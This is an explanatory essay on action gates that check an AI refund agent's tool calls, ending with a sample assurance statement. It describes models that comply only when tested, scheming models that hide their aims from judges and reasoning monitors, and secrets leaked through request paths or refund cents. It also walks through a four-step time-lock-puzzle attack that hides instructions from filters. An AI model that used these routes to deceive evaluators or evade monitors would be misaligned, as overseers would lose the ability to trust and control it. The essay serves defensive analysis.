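The gate must allow both refunds or refuse both, so its approval can't show that a model's intentions are good. A judge model given the same inputs can't show this either. Its verdicts may vary between runs, but the probability of each verdict is the same for A and B.

In a related result, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is consistent with both a model that always complies and one that complies only when tested. To illustrate this, he trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. He stresses that the result limits what evaluators can infer, not what they can enforce. So the shop can hold A and B to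 the same cap without knowing which one it has.

When a company considers loosening its rules, a month without a refused refund is weak evidence for giving the agent a higher limit, because both models would produce that record. A refused refund is more informative but still ambiguous, because a wrong card number could come from a planted instruction, a copying mistake or an attempted theft.

### Harms that break no rule

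Model B could also do damage without proposing any forbidden action. In the terms of *Kairos*, confinement would still hold, but the gate would authorize an action it shouldn't.

The simplest way is to misuse permitted actions, alone or in combination. B could refund $50 to every customer who falsely reports a leak. If the shop adds a limit of $1,000 in any 24 hours, it can lose at most $30,000 this way in 30 days. That is a lot of money, but the limit lets the shop compare its maximum loss with what the agent saves.

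*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agency's agent that books a family's trip. The contract caps spending at €2,000 and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, the gate blocks the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent then requests a rating, but the hotel gets only a 5, so the agent still can't book it. If another hotel paid commission and had a rating of 7, the agent could book it even if a better hotel cost less.

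Work can also satisfy every rule and still be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates and destinations must match. A coding agent that is allowed to edit any file in a project could similarly introduce an error that loses data months later. If the project contains the gate's own code, such an error could break the second condition, so someone other than the agent should review those edits.

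Text can cause harm through the people who read it. The gate can check who receives an email, but not whether the recipient will believe something false. The same problem weakens the hold verdict. When the gate holds a $240 refund for staff to review, the employee may decide based on the agent's own explanation, and the proof then guarantees only that someone approved the refund.

Zhu and Wang reduce this problem by having the agent state its claims in fixed fields, such as tool, target and amount, which the gate compares with its own records. They tested 48 calls in which the claims or the call contradicted those records. A gate that accepted any written justification forwarded all 48 as drafts for later approval, while the full set of checks forwarded none. They wrote both the cases and the rules, so the test shows that the software works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would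 catch a real deception. An accurate explanation that omits something important could still pass.

An agent can also hide data in permitted actions. In David and colleagues' example, the gate records a web request's destination and size but not its path, the part of the address after the site's name. An agent could put a secret in the path of a permitted request, and whoever controls the site could read it.

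Even a refund amount can carry information. Suppose an attacker who is a customer of the shop wants another customer's ten-digit phone number. The agent could send the attacker five refunds of between $1.00 and $1.99, with two digits in the cents of each. In general, a choice among *k* permitted actions can carry log₂ *k* bits. The shop could allow only whole-dollar refunds, but the dollar amounts and the timing would still carry some information. The shop could remove every such signal only by leaving the agent almost nothing to decide.

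Some effects of an action occur after the gate has checked it. A hotel may add charges when the family checks out, for example. Ciliberto and colleagues handle these by recording, before the payment instruction goes out, the most that the provider may charge. Later charges then stay within the budget even if the gate is no longer running, as long as the provider respects that limit and nobody issues a new instruction. This works because a payment can have a maximum, unlike the effects of an email with false advice, which the recipient may act on a year later.

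### More capable models

The proof holds for a model of any ability, so a cap of $1,000 a day still applies when the shop upgrades its model. However, the upgrade may change how much harm an agent can do within the cap and how likely the four conditions are to hold.

A weak model that issues mistaken refunds will probably cost the shop far less than the limit, while a capable model with bad aims could reach it every day. The capable model could also write more persuasive explanations, hide data more cleverly and introduce errors that reviewers are less likely to notice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect this. A rule often stands in for a goal that is harder to define, such as avoiding harm. Following the rule may achieve that goal in ordinary use but fail to when a strong planner searches for the best result the rule permits.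 A more capable agent is also more likely to find an unguarded route or a flaw in the gate itself.

More capable models also help the defence. A better model should make fewer honest mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful judge models were better at recognizing risk and working out what the user intended. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI models to search a draft contract for outcomes that satisfy every clause but nobody would want, such as the trip with mismatched dates. However, even the most capable judge cannot distinguish models A and B if the information it has about them is identical.

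More capable models probably increase the harms from open-ended text and code the most, because nobody can state a maximum for those harms. They have the least effect on harms that a rule caps in dollars or number of actions.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A gate guarantees that a model cannot break a written rule, whatever its inner state, but only while all four conditions hold. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that are wrong in the ordinary sense but break no written rule. For example, the gate would allow a refund for a working kettle. Expressing the policy in numbers makes it easier to check, but the policy can still leave out cases like this.

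OpenAI is much more cautious about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues advise against treating it as protection against scheming, where a model strategically hides its aims. A scheming model may write a request that looks harmless, or it may do damage inside the sandbox, where the judge never reviews its actions. They also recommend other methods, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

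The first reason applies less to a fixed rule than to a judge. A scheming model can make a request for a $5,000 refund sound reasonable to a judge, but a fixed rule just compares $5,000 with the amount the customer paid. The second reason applies to both kinds of gate, because neither can stop an action it never receives.

Anthropic treats action checks and monitoring of reasoning as complementary. It lists four causes of a dangerous action: an agent that is too eager to help, an honest mistake, a planted instruction and a model with aims of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases, even if the model conceals its reasoning. Monitoring can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose written reasoning reveals a bad aim. Both would miss a model that keeps its aim out of its written reasoning and does harm only through permitted actions, which could be true of Model B.

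Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee about consequences needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Without one, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, so people can't rule out harm by checking the text alone.

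Ciliberto and colleagues identify two requirements that connect a rule about records to safety in the world. Fidelity means that the records keep describing the world correctly, and adequacy means that a world matching compliant records is safe. Both are realistic for a spending limit. If the total in the gate's ledger is always at least what the provider has charged, and that total stays below the budget, then actual spending does too. Nobody has a comparable ledger for harmful advice.

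One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also show how uncertainty weakens a guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

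(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.001, this is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Long tasks therefore need either a very accurate world model or a rule that depends on few facts. The refund cap is such a rule, so a shop can promise it today.

### Why filtering text is harder

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It proves that some harmful text will get past any efficient filter outside the model, which seems at first to rule out gates altogether. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve.

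One such puzzle asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* = *pq*

for two large prime numbers *p* and *q*. Anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes, so she can first compute *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *r*^*e* mod *n*, which takes far fewer steps.

The attack uses the puzzle like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the puzzle's solution can unlock it.
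2. She hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the wording of an innocent prompt. A program that generates text chooses among possible words at random, and she replaces the random choices with her hidden data.
3. The filter has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.
4. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

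A second theorem shows that a model's answers can be harmful by some standard and yet look the same as safe answers to any efficient filter that reads them, even one that runs for longer than the model. The standard represents consequences that appear only in the world, and neither the filter nor the model has access to it while running. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

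These theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any current model decodes hidden puzzles. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is broader than the main theorem, which applies only when the filter uses much less compute than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) include this condition, and the 2026 conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

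The results matter most for gates that judge open-ended content. If the planted instruction in the customer's repair report were encrypted, a filter might miss it and the model might follow it. But the refund call would still have to specify the wrong card in a form the payment provider can use, so the gate would refuse it as before. The rule defines what is forbidden, so the gate doesn't rely on a hidden standard of harm.

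This advantage disappears when an argument is free text, such as the body of an email, a shell command or a piece of code. The gate can still check the email's recipient, but checking the body runs into the difficulties that Ball and colleagues describe. A company can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the agent less freedom. If the shop's agent must choose from ten approved messages, a fixed rule can check the choice. This prevents the agent from inventing a false message, though it could still choose the wrong one.

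### A sample assurance statement

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what evidence supports it. For the shop's refund agent, with the daily limit added, such a statement might read as follows.

**Promise.** Whatever model runs the agent and whatever text it reads, the agent will not:

- bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid;
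- send a refund to any card except the one that paid;
- refund more than $100 at once without a recorded staff approval for that exact refund;
- refund more than $1,000 in total in any 24 hours.

**Conditions.** The promise holds only while all of these are true:

| Condition | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate holds a credential that can move money | The shop's security team | Attempted refunds by every known route, checked against the provider's records |
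| The agent can't change the gate, its policy or its records | The shop's security team | Access settings and attempted changes from the agent's account |
| Order records are correct and include refunds that staff make by hand | The shop's finance team | A daily comparison with the provider's records |
| The gate checks each refund and reserves the amount in one step | The gate's developer | Tests with many simultaneous refunds |
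| The provider pays exactly the approved amount, once, to the approved card | The payment provider | The provider's contract and the same daily comparison |
| The gate refuses a refund if it can't reach a verdict | The gate's developer | Tests with missing records and a failed connection |

**Exclusions.** The shop does not promise that:

- customers deserve the refunds they receive, so undeserved refunds could cost up to $1,000 in any 24 hours;
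- the agent will pay every refund that the shop owes;
- the agent's messages to customers and staff are true, or that staff approve only proper refunds;
- the agent can't pass on private information in a message or through the size and timing of refunds;
- the model has good intentions, even if the gate has never refused one of its refunds.

The promise still holds if the model changes, as long as the agent's access and the format of its calls stay the same. If the tools, the policy, the agent's access or the provider's interface changes, the shop withdraws the promise until it has repeated the tests in the table.
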